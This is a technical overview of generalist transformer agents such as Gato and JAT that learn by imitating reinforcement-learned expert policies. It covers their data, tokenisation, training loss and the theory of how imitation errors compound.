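# Generalist transformer agents trained to imitate reinforcement-learned expert policies

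## Reinforcement-learned experts, imitation and transformers: the background

A generalist transformer agent is a single neural network that carries out many different control tasks, such as playing video games, steering simulated bodies and moving a robot arm. One way to build such a network is by imitation. Engineers first train a separate specialist agent, the expert, for each task or family of tasks, usually by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward). They then record what the experts do and train one network, the student, to reproduce the recorded actions. The best-known student is Gato, which the AI company DeepMind presented in May 2022. According to *A Generalist Agent* (2022), Gato uses one set of weights to play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

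The student gets no reward during training. It learns to predict which button its experts would press, whereas the experts were trained to score points. Much of the interest in these systems lies in how far that difference matters.

### How an agent becomes an expert

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a loop between an agent and an environment. The environment is everything outside the agent, such as a game console, a physics simulator, or a workbench with blocks on it. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a screen image, and picks an action, such as a button press. The environment changes in response and returns a new observation and a numerical reward. The agent picks actions according to its policy, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in situation s. An episode is one run from start to finish. Its trajectory is the record of its observations,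 actions and rewards, and its return is the sum of those rewards. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's aim as the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms also shrink later rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the faster route gives a higher return.

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The agent gets +1 when the opponent misses, −1 when it misses, and no reward otherwise. The button press that decided the point may come dozens of frames before the reward, and nobody tells the agent which press it was.

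The deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that produced many of the early Atari experts, learns a value for each action. Q(s,a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest value, but occasionally takes a random one to learn what the alternatives lead to. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, training compares Q(s,a) with a slightly better-informed estimate, r + γ max Q(s′,a′), and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference. Over many repetitions, the value of a won point spreads backwards to the frames that led to it. This process is slow. In *Actor-Mimic*, Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015) trained each expert on up to 50 million frames, and each could play only one game.

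### Copying, with and without the rewards

Behaviour cloning skips the trial and error. Suppose that an expert has played many rounds of a paddle game with three buttons (up, down, stay), and that someone has saved every screen with the button the expert pressed. The student sees a screen and outputs a probability for each button. In one frame the ball is above the paddle, the expert pressed "up", and the student gives "up" a probability of 0.5. The loss is the negative logarithm of that number, about 0.69. Training nudges the weights so that "up" becomes more likely on this screen and on screens like it; at a probability of 0.9 the loss is down to about 0.11. Over the whole set of recordings the student minimises

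L = −Σ log π_student(a_expert | s).

This sum contains no reward, so if the expert tended to jitter the paddle while the ball was far away, training pushes the student towards the jitter as hard as towards the interception. A student that makes a small mistake may also end up with its paddle somewhere the expert never was, and the recordings hold no example of what to do there. Murphy describes one remedy, called Dagger, which is to let the student play, record what the expert would have done in the situations the student reached, and train on those actions as well.

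Offline reinforcement learning starts from the same kind of recordings but uses the rewards in them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines it as reinforcement learning from previously collected data, with no further collection. If the recorded player returned the ball with either the middle or the edge of the paddle, and edge shots won more points, an offline learner can shift towards edge shots, while a behaviour-cloned student reproduces the mixture it was shown.

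This advantage can persist even when all the recordings come from good players. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) gives the example of a robot crossing rooms, where many actions will do on the open floor but a narrow doorway requires a particular one. Its analysis shows that where such critical states are rare, offline reinforcement learning can do better than copying on expert or near-expert data, because it can settle on good-enough actions across the open floor while the copying policy keeps reproducing the range of actions in the data. At the doorway, the two methods do equally well. The proof covers one algorithm in a simplified setting, and its extension to other algorithms is a conjecture.

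The experts were trained by online reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts and learns from what happens. Murphy considers offline learning fundamentally more limited, because an offline learner cannot explore the consequences of its own actions. Online learning requires playing time, which is easy to get in an Atari emulator but hard to get on a physical robot.

### Why a trajectory can look like a sentence

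A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *On Transforming Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, explain its central operation, self-attention. The network computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. It compares one token's query with the keys of the others, turns the match scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values, so each position collects information from the other positions relevant to it. Models that generate text mask later tokens, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. After many such layers, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that did come next.

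The tokens in this procedure need not be words. A trajectory is also a sequence, made up of alternating observations and actions. Once engineers have turned screens, joint angles and button presses into tokens or vectors, a transformer can predict the next item from the earlier ones. When the next item is an expert's action, next-token prediction is behaviour cloning, except that the student's input includes some history as well as the current frame. During play, the network sends its predicted action to the environment, the environment's response is added to the sequence, and the network predicts again.

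### From merged Atari players to Gato

Researchers were training a single student network to imitate several experts before they used transformers for this. Two groups published the idea in November 2015, on the same day according to the survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Both used DQN experts on Atari games, and their students were convolutional networks, the standard image-processing networks of the time.

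Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Distillation*, trained one expert per game, let each expert play, and stored the screens together with the expert's values for all available actions. They then compared three ways of training a student network on this data. Copying the raw values worked badly, because the choice between two actions often depends on a tiny difference in value, which barely affects a squared error. On Breakout, this student reached 34% of the expert's score, while one that copied only the expert's top action reached 78%. The best method turned the values into probabilities, sharpened so that small gaps counted, and the student trained to match the whole distribution reached 95%.

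With that method, a student trained on three games averaged 116.9% of its teachers' scores. A network of the same design that learned the three games together by reinforcement learning averaged 83.5%. A larger student, with four times the parameters of a single expert, averaged 89.3% on ten games. These averages are geometric means, and the ten-game student's results varied widely: it scored 155% of its teacher on Seaquest and 32% on Space Invaders. In preliminary runs, joint reinforcement learning on all ten games had failed to beat chance on most of them.

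A policy distilled from an expert can outperform that expert. Rusu and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, meaning that the distilled policy is smoother than the noisy one it copies. Their single-game results are consistent with this explanation, as students with a quarter of the expert's parameters averaged 108% of its score.

Actor-Mimic also trained its student to match the experts' action probabilities, but the student played the games while it learned, and the experts supplied the targets for the situations it encountered. Parisotto and colleagues found that this worked better than training on the experts' own play. Their main student covered eight games with a network no larger than one expert's, and a bigger version covered thirteen. They describe the eight-game student as close to expert level on seven games, which is generous. Its average score late in training was 288%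 of the expert's on Atlantis, 127% on Breakout, 109% on Enduro, 94% on Boxing, 78% on Pong, 68% on Space Invaders, 59% on Crazy Climber and 28% on Seaquest. The survey also overstates the results when it says that the students in both papers matched or outperformed their teachers, since the ten-game student of Rusu and colleagues fell well short on several games.

Parisotto and colleagues also used the bigger network as a starting point for reinforcement learning on seven further games. This clearly sped up learning on Breakout, Star Gunner and Video Pinball. It had a small effect on Krull and Road Runner and none on Gopher, and it slowed learning on Robotank, the only first-person 3D game in the set.

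The percentages in both papers are raw ratios, the student's score divided by the expert's, and they can mislead. Pong scores run from −21 to 21, and a player who presses buttons at random loses nearly every point. Measured from that floor, the Actor-Mimic student's 78% on Pong becomes roughly 89%. Later work mostly uses the expert-normalised score, which builds the floor in:

100 × (student − random) / (expert − random).

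A random policy then scores 0 and the expert 100%. Putting a human player in the expert's place gives the human-normalised score.

Transformers had entered reinforcement learning by 2020, at first as replacements for older kinds of memory inside ordinary reward-driven agents. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used one in place of the reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each trajectory was written as a repeating sequence of the return still to come, the state and the action, and the network learned to predict the action. At playing time the user states a desired return, such as 20 points in the paddle game, and the program lowers the request by one after each point won. This method, called return conditioning, is appealing because the training recordings need not show good play. In one illustration, a model trained on random walks on a graph produced shortest paths when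 asked for the highest possible return.

Trained on recordings of mixed quality, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on three simulated walking tasks, on a scale where an expert scores 100. CQL, a leading offline reinforcement-learning method, averaged 63.9, and plain behaviour cloning averaged 46.4. On Atari, with 1% of a DQN agent's recorded experience, the Decision Transformer beat CQL on Breakout but scored far below it on Q*bert. Its Breakout score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 when its input was limited to the current step, perhaps because the network uses earlier moves to infer which of many recorded players it is continuing.

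Chen and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with behavior cloning on only the best tenth of the recordings, ranked by return. Cloning did about as well on the simulated control tasks but far worse on Atari, where data were scarce. So with plenty of data, imitating only the best recordings can achieve much of what return conditioning does.

The method still has two weaknesses. Murphy warns that in stochastic environments a high recorded return may have been luck, and requesting that return then makes the agent repeat the gamble without the same luck. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names trajectory stitching as the central limitation, because the method struggles to join the good opening of one recorded run to the good ending of another.

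Gato kept the sequence format but dropped the requested return. In *A Generalist Agent*, the technical paper behind DeepMind's announcement, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained it "in a purely supervised manner" to predict logged actions, along with text. Three of the paper's contributors, Emilio Parisotto, Sergio Gómez Colmenarejo and Raia Hadsell, had worked on the 2015 papers, in which students were trained on the expert's full output for each screen. If an expert assigns 60% to "up", 39% to "stay" and 1% to "down", such a student learns that staying put is nearly as good as going up and that going down is a blunder. Gato learned from logs, which record only the action taken, such as "up". A log gives less information per frame, but the student doesn't need access to the expert's network and can learn from any recording of observations and actions.

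Gato also covered a wider range of tasks than the 2015 students, which played at most thirteen games on one console. Its 604 training tasks included playing Atari games, following written instructions in grid worlds, and controlling simulated walking bodies and a real robot arm. These tasks required outputs as different as button presses and joint torques.

### Three questions about the students

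Theoretical results limit how well an agent can perform by imitation, and expert-normalised scores on the training tasks show how close students have come to their experts in practice. A student may fall short because of the imitation itself, the size of its network or the need to learn many tasks with one set of weights. Controlled comparisons between agents trained on the same tasks with and without rewards help to distinguish these causes.

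Held-out tasks, from which the student saw no data in its main training, test how well it handles new tasks. The student may get help from fine-tuning, which is further training of its weights on a small amount of data from the new task. Or its weights may stay fixed while its input includes a demonstration or some recent experience; a resulting change in behaviour is called in-context adaptation. Robots and computer-use agents add evidence from settings where conditions vary more than in an emulator.

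High scores on the training tasks cannot show whether the students pursue goals or only reproduce what the experts did. Pursuing a goal means continuing to bring about an outcome when circumstances change, including in circumstances the expert never met. Suppose the ball in the paddle game starts to bounce at unfamiliar angles. One student might still get its paddle to the ball, while another keeps making the movements that suited the old bounces. On the original game, the two could press the same buttons and earn the same score. The evidence has to come from tests that alter the task and from studies of what the network computes to produce its next action.

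## How Gato and its open reproduction are built and trained

Gato's training data covered 596 control tasks and eight collections of text and images. The control recordings total about 1.5 trillion tokens, and 85.3% of the training input came from them.

### From raw recordings to training episodes

DeepMind recorded many of the experts while they were still learning. For each Atari game, Reed and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps and kept about 20,000 randomly chosen episodes from its training. These episodes include a lot of poor play from early in training, so the researchers dropped every episode whose return was below 80% of what they called the expert return.

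The expert return is the best average that the agent kept up over a long run of consecutive episodes. If R_i is the return of the i-th recorded episode and N is the number of episodes, it equals

max over j of (R_j + R_{j+1} + … + R_{j+W−1}) / W,

where the window W is 1,000 episodes or a tenth of N, whichever is smaller. Suppose that an agent's best stretch of 1,000 games averaged 400 points. The cut-off is then 320. One freak game of 900 points hardly moves the average, so it doesn't raise the bar for the others, but the game itself stays in the training data even if the agent played it early on and got lucky.

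The filter seems to have been strict. Twenty thousand episodes for each of the 51 standard Atari games would make about a million, but the training set holds some 63,400, or roughly 6%. Gato's loss contains no reward, but rewards determined which episodes it was trained on. Chen and colleagues tested the Decision Transformer against a baseline that was similar in this respect, because it cloned only the best tenth of the recordings.

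The datasets also differ in size, and DeepMind did not sample them in proportion. Training ran for a million steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 524 billion tokens, around a third of the size of the control data. The standard Atari games supplied only 1.26 billion tokens but filled 9.5% of the batches, so Gato trained on each Atari recording roughly 40 times. A set of simulated bodies with strongly randomised physics supplied 791 billion tokens and filled 3% of the batches, which covered about a fiftieth of that data.

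### Who the experts were

Most of the recordings came from reinforcement-learning agents, though not always from one agent per task. Most of the names in the right-hand column below are reinforcement-learning algorithms.

| Environment | Training tasks | Source of the actions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab (first-person 3D levels) | 254 | One IMPALA agent, trained jointly on 18 levels |
| DeepMind Control Suite (simulated bodies) | 110 | D4PG agents working from joint readings, MPO-based agents working from images |
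| Atari | 79 | A Muesli agent for each game |
| BabyAI (instructions in a grid world) | 46 | A scripted bot |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | MPO, with access to the simulator's internal state |
| Modular RL (walkers with limbs removed) | 38 | A D4PG agent for each body |
| Procgen (randomly generated arcade games) | 16 | An R2D2 agent for each game |
| Manipulation Playground (simulated robot arm) | 4 | A CRR agent, trained on human demonstrations |
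| Block stacking, simulated and real | 2 | A camera-based policy that had itself learned by imitation |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 1 | A Muesli agent |

A single IMPALA agent supplied the data for 254 of Gato's control tasks, or 43% of them. The agent had trained on 18 DeepMind Lab levels whose maps change with every episode. Reed and colleagues ran it on those levels and on 237 handcrafted ones, and set one of the 255 aside for testing. The agent had not trained on the handcrafted levels, so a student that matches it there has matched only a generalist playing unfamiliar levels. The count of 254 tasks overstates their variety, because many of the handcrafted levels share nearly the same map and differ mainly in details such as wall colour and lighting.

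The BabyAI bot is a program, not a learned policy, and it works out an optimal solution using information that a normal player doesn't have. This makes it awkward to imitate. Suppose that a key lies behind one of two closed doors. The bot walks straight to the correct door, while the student sees two identical doors. From many recordings, the student can learn that the bot goes left about half the time, but not when. A good player with the student's view would check one door and then the other, but the bot doesn't demonstrate this search because it already has the key's location.

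In the Manipulation Playground, by contrast, Gato had more precise information than the CRR agent. The CRR agent had learned from camera images of human demonstrations, using offline reinforcement learning, while Gato received the exact state of the physics simulator.

The block-stacking data has the longest history. In *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021) first used reinforcement learning to train a policy in simulation, with access to the exact position of every object. A real robot has only cameras and joint sensors, so they trained a second policy on those inputs to imitate the first. They used DAgger, in which the first policy corrects the second as it acts, and this clearly beat behaviour cloning on the first policy's own runs. DeepMind then recorded successful stacks by a policy of this kind and trained Gato on them by behaviour cloning. Gato therefore imitates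 a policy that was itself trained by imitation, but without the corrections that policy received. The recordings may still contain some useful recoveries, since the policy that made them had learned to recover from its own mistakes.

### Turning a joint reading into a token

Gato represents most of its raw data as integers before turning it into the sequences of vectors that its transformer processes. Text uses the integers from 0 to 31,999, each standing for a word or part of a word. Button presses are already integers, but joint angles, speeds and torques are continuous, so Gato sorts them into bins.

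Take a joint angle of 0.5 radians. The program first compresses it with a formula from audio coding, called mu-law encoding:

F(x) = sgn(x) · log(100|x| + 1) / log(256 · 100 + 1).

For x = 0.5 this gives 3.932 / 10.150, or 0.387. The program clips values to the range from −1 to 1 and divides that range into 1,024 equal bins. Counting from 0, 0.387 falls in bin 710. The program then adds 32,000 to avoid overlap with the text tokens, so the joint angle becomes token 32,710.

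The logarithm makes the bins narrowest near zero, where small differences are likely to matter. Readings of 0 and 0.01 are 34 bins apart, while readings of 0.50 and 0.51 fall in adjacent bins, 710 and 711. Readings of 5.00 and 5.01 share a bin, as do all readings above 256. This lets one scheme cover joint angles of a fraction of a radian and velocities in the hundreds, without setting a scale for each robot.

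Gato does not compress actions, because they already lie between −1 and 1 in all of its environments. A torque of 0.5 falls in bin 768 and becomes token 32,768. The bins are about 0.002 wide, which limits how finely Gato can control a motor.

Gato cuts images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 80 by 64 pixels gives 5 × 4 = 20 patches. A small convolutional network turns each patch directly into a vector, without converting it to integers first. This vector is the same size as the vectors that a lookup table provides for the integer tokens. The program then adds a learned code for the patch's row and column, measured relative to the whole image. For example, a patch that spans the second quarter of the image's height gets a row code between 32 and 64 on a scale of 128. During training the program picks a random code from that range, and during play it uses the middle one, 48.

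Each timestep then follows a fixed order: any text, the image patches from left to right and top to bottom, the numerical readings, a separator token, and the action. Each observation token also has an embedding that marks its position within the timestep, while all action tokens share a single embedding.

### The loss and the network

Reed and colleagues trained Gato to predict the next token, but only where that token was text or part of an expert's action. For one sequence the loss is

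L = −Σ m(l) · log p(token_l | token_1, …, token_{l−1}),

where the mask m(l) is 1 for text and action tokens and 0 for everything else. The network reads the image patches and joint angles, and they affect its predictions, but it pays no penalty for failing to foresee them.

With the 80 by 64 image above and a single button press, a timestep takes 22 tokens: 20 patches, the separator and the action. Only the action token contributes to the loss. Gato's training therefore resembles a language model's, but a game recording provides a learning signal at about one position in 22, while text provides one at every position. The loss also doesn't directly train the network to predict how the game responds to a button press, though the network may learn some of this if it helps to predict the expert's actions.

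Gato is a fairly ordinary transformer with 24 layers and 1.18 billion parameters. DeepMind trained it for about four days on a 16 by 16 grid of Google's TPU v3 chips. DeepMind limited the model to this size so that it could control a real robot arm in real time.

Reed and colleagues did not report prediction loss on held-out data because it did not correlate well with the agent's return on the held-out tasks. This makes sense for behaviour cloning, since a model can predict nearly all of an expert's button presses and still miss the few that decide a game.

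### How Gato acts

When Gato acts in an environment, the program usually begins by filling part of the input with a prompt, such as a recorded demonstration of the task. It then adds the first observation from the environment, and Gato outputs a probability for every possible next token. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the sequence, and these steps repeat until the action is complete. The program then converts the action's tokens into torques or a button press for the environment, and the process repeats with the next observation.

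For an arm with seven motors, a single action takes seven rounds, one token per motor. Each token is predicted from the ones before it, which helps keep the motor commands consistent. Suppose the expert passed an obstacle on the left in half of its runs and on the right in the other half. If the first token moves the arm left, the remaining six can be chosen to match. Predicting all seven independently might mix the two routes and drive the arm into the obstacle.

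The real robot's controller needs an action every 0.05 seconds, which is too little time to generate action tokens one at a time. DeepMind therefore blanked out the action tokens in the robot training input, so that the network could produce the whole action at once, and cut the context to a single timestep. The full-size model still missed the deadline by about 0.01 seconds. Blanking out the tokens removed the coordination between motors, and cutting the context removed any memory of what the arm had just done. Success on the physical robot therefore did not depend on the long context that is supposed to be an advantage of transformers.

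Elsewhere, Gato's context window holds the last 1,024 tokens, which covers 46 timesteps in the 22-token example and fewer for a body with dozens of joint readings. DeepMind found it helpful to carry over some of the network's internal activations from before the window, a technique called Transformer-XL memory, although training had not used it. When Gato acts, the actions in the window are its own, whereas in training they were always an expert's. This mismatch is known to cause problems for agents trained by imitation.

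### How the network knows which task it faces

An agent can identify an Atari game from one screen, and in BabyAI the observation includes the instruction. But all Meta-World tasks use the same arm, sensors and motors, so the agent may not be able to tell from the first few readings what the arm is supposed to do.

DeepMind used prompts rather than numbers to identify each task, partly following the example of language models. A quarter of the training sequences began with part of another episode from the same expert on the same task. Half of these prompts came from the end of the episode, and the other half from a random point in it. The end of an episode often shows the completed task, such as one block stacked on another, so it roughly indicates the goal.

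It is less clear whether Gato treats the prompt as a goal. The network could use the final frames as an outcome to bring about, or only to recognise the task and then do what the expert did on it. Either would lower the loss on the training tasks, because the loss depends only on how well the network predicts the expert's next action.

*RoboCat* (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, 2023) describes a later DeepMind agent for robot arms that encodes joint readings and actions exactly as Gato does, but is also given an explicit goal, an image of the completed task, at every timestep. Any recorded episode's own last image can serve as the goal, so even a failed attempt is a valid example of how to reach the state it ended in. For successful episodes, training also uses the last image of a different success on the same task, which teaches the network that the goal image represents a task rather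 than one exact arrangement of objects. Each image takes 64 tokens, so RoboCat's 1,024-token window holds only about three timesteps.

### JAT, the open reproduction

DeepMind did not release Gato's weights or its control data. *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent* (Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues, 2024) describes an open counterpart called JAT, built with researchers from Hugging Face. The network is less than a sixth the size of Gato and took about nine days to train on eight V100 graphics processors. Hugging Face released the weights, the recordings and the experts, and its *Model Card for Jat* gives the few lines of code that load the model.

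JAT learned from text, images and 157 control tasks: 57 Atari games, 39 BabyAI tasks, 50 Meta-World tasks and 11 MuJoCo tasks with simulated bodies. The BabyAI recordings again came from the benchmark's scripted bot. For every other task, Gallouédec and colleagues trained a separate agent with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and recorded it after training. They ended Meta-World episodes at 100 steps because otherwise much of the data would have shown a robot arm holding still after finishing its task.

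JAT's experts are public, so their weaknesses can be checked. They score below a human player on 14 of the Atari games. The expert for Venture never scores a point, and the one for Bowling does slightly worse than random play. The Asterix expert averages about 3,700 points, while the R2D2 algorithm has reached 999,153. An agent that copied these experts perfectly would still play such games badly. Expert-normalised scores for JAT and Gato are not directly comparable, because they are measured against different experts.

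The biggest design difference between JAT and Gato is how each represents a timestep. Gato uses a token for every joint reading and every patch of the screen. JAT always uses two vectors, one for the whole observation and one for the whole action. For a simulated body, it adds the latest reward to the list of readings, pads the list to 377 numbers and passes it through a single linear layer. For a game, a convolutional network with attention layers condenses the entire screen into one vector. Gallouédec and colleagues calculate that JAT can therefore fit 19 times as many timesteps in its context as Gato on Atari and more than 25 times as many on Meta-World. The drawback is that one vector of 768 numbers has to represent everything on the screen, including a ball a few pixels wide.

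For continuous actions, Gato assigns a probability to each of the 1,024 bins, while JAT outputs the numbers directly and is trained to reduce the squared error. The best guess under squared error is the average, so if the expert goes left half the time and right half the time, JAT will be drawn towards the middle, whereas Gato can learn to do either. This matters little when the expert does nearly the same thing each time, as many trained control agents do. The size of the squared error also depends on the task, so Gallouédec and colleagues set weights by hand, multiplying the loss by 10 for most MuJoCo tasks and by 50 for Meta-World. They acknowledge that a more systematic way of choosing these weights would surely help.

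### Does it help to predict observations as well?

Gato's mask excludes everything the environment produces from the training loss. Reed and colleagues didn't test whether this was a good choice. Predicting the next observation might force the network to learn how the environment works, which should help it to act, but it might also use up capacity on details irrelevant to the action.

Gallouédec and colleagues tried it on six tasks: two Atari games, two Meta-World tasks and two MuJoCo bodies. Their loss was

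L = κ · L_obs + (1 − κ) · L_act,

so that κ sets the weight on predicting observations. With no observation prediction, the network reached 94.5% of expert level, give or take 1.1 points. With κ at 0.005, it reached 99.1%, give or take 0.4. That removes most of the remaining gap to the experts. With κ at 0.5, the extra task got in the way and scores dropped, and the other small values made little difference in either direction.

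The paper's claim that this settles an open question goes too far. Six tasks is a small sample, and the best κ came from the same six tasks that produced the 99.1%. The margins of error come from 100 test episodes per task, so they don't measure how much the result would change if the network were retrained. But RoboCat provides some independent support, since Bousmalis and colleagues found that it did better when it also predicted image tokens. They had it predict the image five timesteps ahead because consecutive frames look so alike that a network could do well by repeating the current one. The two systems encode images in very different ways, which makes it more likely that the benefit is real, if perhaps modest.

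### Does JAT need to be told the task?

JAT uses no prompt. Gallouédec and colleagues objected that prompting requires a demonstration for every task, and they expected the reward in JAT's input to identify the task instead. A robot arm that starts to close a drawer it should be opening would receive low rewards and could change course. This approach removes the need for demonstrations but requires the environment to supply rewards during play. The reward also gives no information about the task at the first step, when its value in the input is always zero.

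An experiment on ten randomly chosen Meta-World tasks tested how ambiguous the task is when the network's input doesn't include rewards. It compared three arrangements: a separate network for each task, one network for all ten without rewards in its input, and one network for all ten with them. The shared network without rewards still reached an interquartile mean of 97.6% of expert level, so in most cases the starting position is enough to identify the task. For example, if a window starts open, the task is presumably to close it.

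That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the interquartile mean leaves out the lowest quarter of the scores. With ten tasks, two could fail completely without affecting it, and the ambiguous tasks are the ones that would fail. The plain average, which includes them, showed the widest gap between the arrangements, and Gallouédec and colleagues attribute this to a few ambiguous tasks on which the agent often fails. Some of the gap between the separate and shared networks may instead arise because a separate network doesn't have to divide its capacity among ten tasks.

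The evidence that the reward helps is weak. A randomly chosen run with rewards outperforms one without them 51.8% of the time, give or take 2.5 points. The paper describes this effect as significant, but the range includes 50%, which would mean no effect. Ten tasks are also easier to tell apart than fifty. When JAT trained on all fifty, with rewards in its input, it did no better than random play on a few of them, including one where the arm has to put a ball through a hoop. Gallouédec and colleagues suspect that the network could not tell which task it was doing, but they have not tested this.

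## What theory says a copying agent can and cannot reach

A student's mistakes can take it into situations that its expert's recordings don't cover. Much of the theory of imitation is about how much this mismatch hurts the student's performance, and when the harm is small.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a student has to drive a car for T steps. On the roads the expert drove, it picks a different action from the expert's with probability e at each step. A good step costs 0 and a bad one costs up to 1. In the worst case the first wrong action puts the car in a ditch, where the recordings offer no help, and every step from then on costs 1. The first mistake falls on step t with a probability of at most e, and it spoils T − t + 1 steps. Adding this up over all the steps gives

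e·T + e·(T − 1) + … + e·1 = e·T(T + 1)/2.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) uses this reasoning to show that the performance gap between the copying agent and the expert can grow with the square of the episode's length T, to at most T²e.

Gato's block-stacking robot makes 400 decisions in a 20-second attempt. If one action in 10,000 is wrong and each mistake spoils all the remaining steps, the robot loses about 8 steps per attempt on average. Doubling the attempt to 800 steps quadruples the loss to about 32. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the average losses would be 0.04 and 0.08 steps.

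Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) designed DAgger to avoid this growth in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger adds the expert's corrections of the student's runs to the earlier data, trains a new student on all of it, and repeats.

The bound depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Suppose the student controls the first part of a run and then hands over to the expert. Moving the handover one step later changes one action, which is wrong with probability e and, if wrong, adds at most u. It takes T such moves to turn a T-step run controlled entirely by the expert into one controlled entirely by the student, so the extra cost is at most u·T·e. If e is 0.0001 and any mistake takes at most 5 steps to repair, the extra cost is at most 0.2 over 400 steps and 0.4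 over 800.

In this second bound, e is the error rate in the student's own situations, which are more varied than the expert's and may be harder to learn. The gain also disappears if mistakes are irreparable, because u can then be as large as T. DAgger also needs an expert that can supply actions for the student's situations during training. This is much easier for a trained network than for a human driver, so Parisotto and colleagues could train their Atari student in much this way, whereas Gato learned only from recordings.

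### Why copying often does better than the quadratic bound

The quadratic bound takes the per-step error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, started instead from the number of recorded episodes and studied students trained with the logarithmic loss, which Gato also uses. Because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, this training in effect fits the probability of the expert's whole sequence of choices.

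Their proof therefore uses ρ, the probability that the student and expert disagree at least once in an episode. Until the first disagreement, both pass through the same situations, so ρ is the same whether the expert or the student chooses the actions. The proof therefore doesn't need to account for the mismatch between the situations they encounter. The student loses nothing in an episode without a disagreement and at most R, the largest possible return, in an episode with one. Its expected loss is then at most R·ρ.

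The number of recordings limits ρ directly. Take a candidate policy that departs from the expert in 4% of episodes. The chance that 100 recorded episodes fail to expose it is 0.96 to the power of 100, or about 1.7%, however long the episodes are. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation, Foster and colleagues prove that

expert's return − student's return ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

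where n is the number of recorded episodes, |Π| is the number of policies the student could have ended up with, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. A real network can represent infinitely many policies, so other measures of its complexity replace |Π|.

The car example shows how this fits with the older result. An error rate of 0.0001 over 400 steps gives up to a 4% chance of a mistake. The loss is then at most 0.04 × 400 = 16, which equals T²e. Under the old analysis, doubling the episode length also doubles the chance of a mistake, so the limit rises to 64. If there are enough recordings to keep ρ at 4%, the limit rises only to 32. If ρ stays at 4% and the car earns a single point for arriving, the limit is 0.04 at either length.

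This guarantee has three main conditions:

- The student must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, from the inputs it receives.
- The student must use shared weights across steps, as transformers do. With a separate policy for every step there is more to learn as T grows, and the quadratic growth returns.
- The expert must be deterministic. With an expert that acts partly at random, the general guarantee shrinks with the square root of n, so halving the gap can take four times as many recordings.

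Where all three hold, consulting the expert during training cannot improve the worst case by more than a constant factor. Foster and colleagues give artificial examples in which consulting the expert still helps a great deal. In one, the expert's first move is very complicated to copy, but any error is easy to correct on the second move. A student that can query the expert learns the correction and ignores the complicated first move.

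They also trained students on recordings of reinforcement-learned experts for a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beam Rider. The gap between student and expert did not grow with episode length. It did grow on a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings require a more complicated expert. But each student had the same architecture as its expert and only one task to learn, so these tests satisfied the first condition by design.

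### Where a generalist student breaks the conditions

Gato has to fit hundreds of policies into one network, and some of its experts used information that it never receives. It learned from agents recorded at different stages of their training, so even a deterministic expert can look random in the data. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) analyzes the case where a model cannot represent its expert, in which errors can again build up over the sequence. A learner can avoid this buildup in principle, but the paper shows a limit to how far any computationally efficient method can reduce it.

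*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that, with continuous actions such as joint torques, the student's error can grow exponentially with episode length, even if the system is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. The instability comes from feedback between the system and the student's slightly wrong corrections. If each step enlarged a deviation by 5%, an initial error of 0.001 would reach 0.13 after 100 steps and 17 after 200.

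Gato's 1,024 bins make its actions formally discrete, but this probably gives little protection against compounding errors. A student that often picks a neighbouring bin will disagree with the expert at least once in nearly every episode, so ρ is close to 1 and the guarantee of Foster and colleagues is almost vacuous. Exponential error growth is a worst case, though, and the walking experiment showed no sign of it despite using continuous actions. Training on recordings that stray from the expert's usual path also helps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both this remedy and having the student commit to several actions at a time.

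### How a student can beat its teachers

These bounds limit how far a student can fall below the policy in its recordings. They still allow the student to outscore the expert that produced the recordings, because the recorded policy can be better than that expert.

Selecting the good episodes is one way to achieve this. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) uses a game to show both the power and the limits of this method. A player picks a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Picking three diamonds always wins, opening with a heart wins half the time regardless of the later picks, and any other sequence loses. Players who choose at random win 3/8 of their games.

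A student trained only on the winning games copies the proportions of moves in them. A third of these games open with a diamond, and all of those continue with two more. The student therefore wins 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 of its games, which is far better than its teachers but worse than a player who always picks diamonds. It opens with a heart too often because the random players usually lost after opening with a diamond, whereas the student would always win from there. If it repeatedly plays new games and retrains on its own wins, its success rate rises to 3/4, then 5/6, then 9/10. Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining converges on the best policy in their setting. This is no longer pure imitation, because the student is learning from the rewards of its own play.

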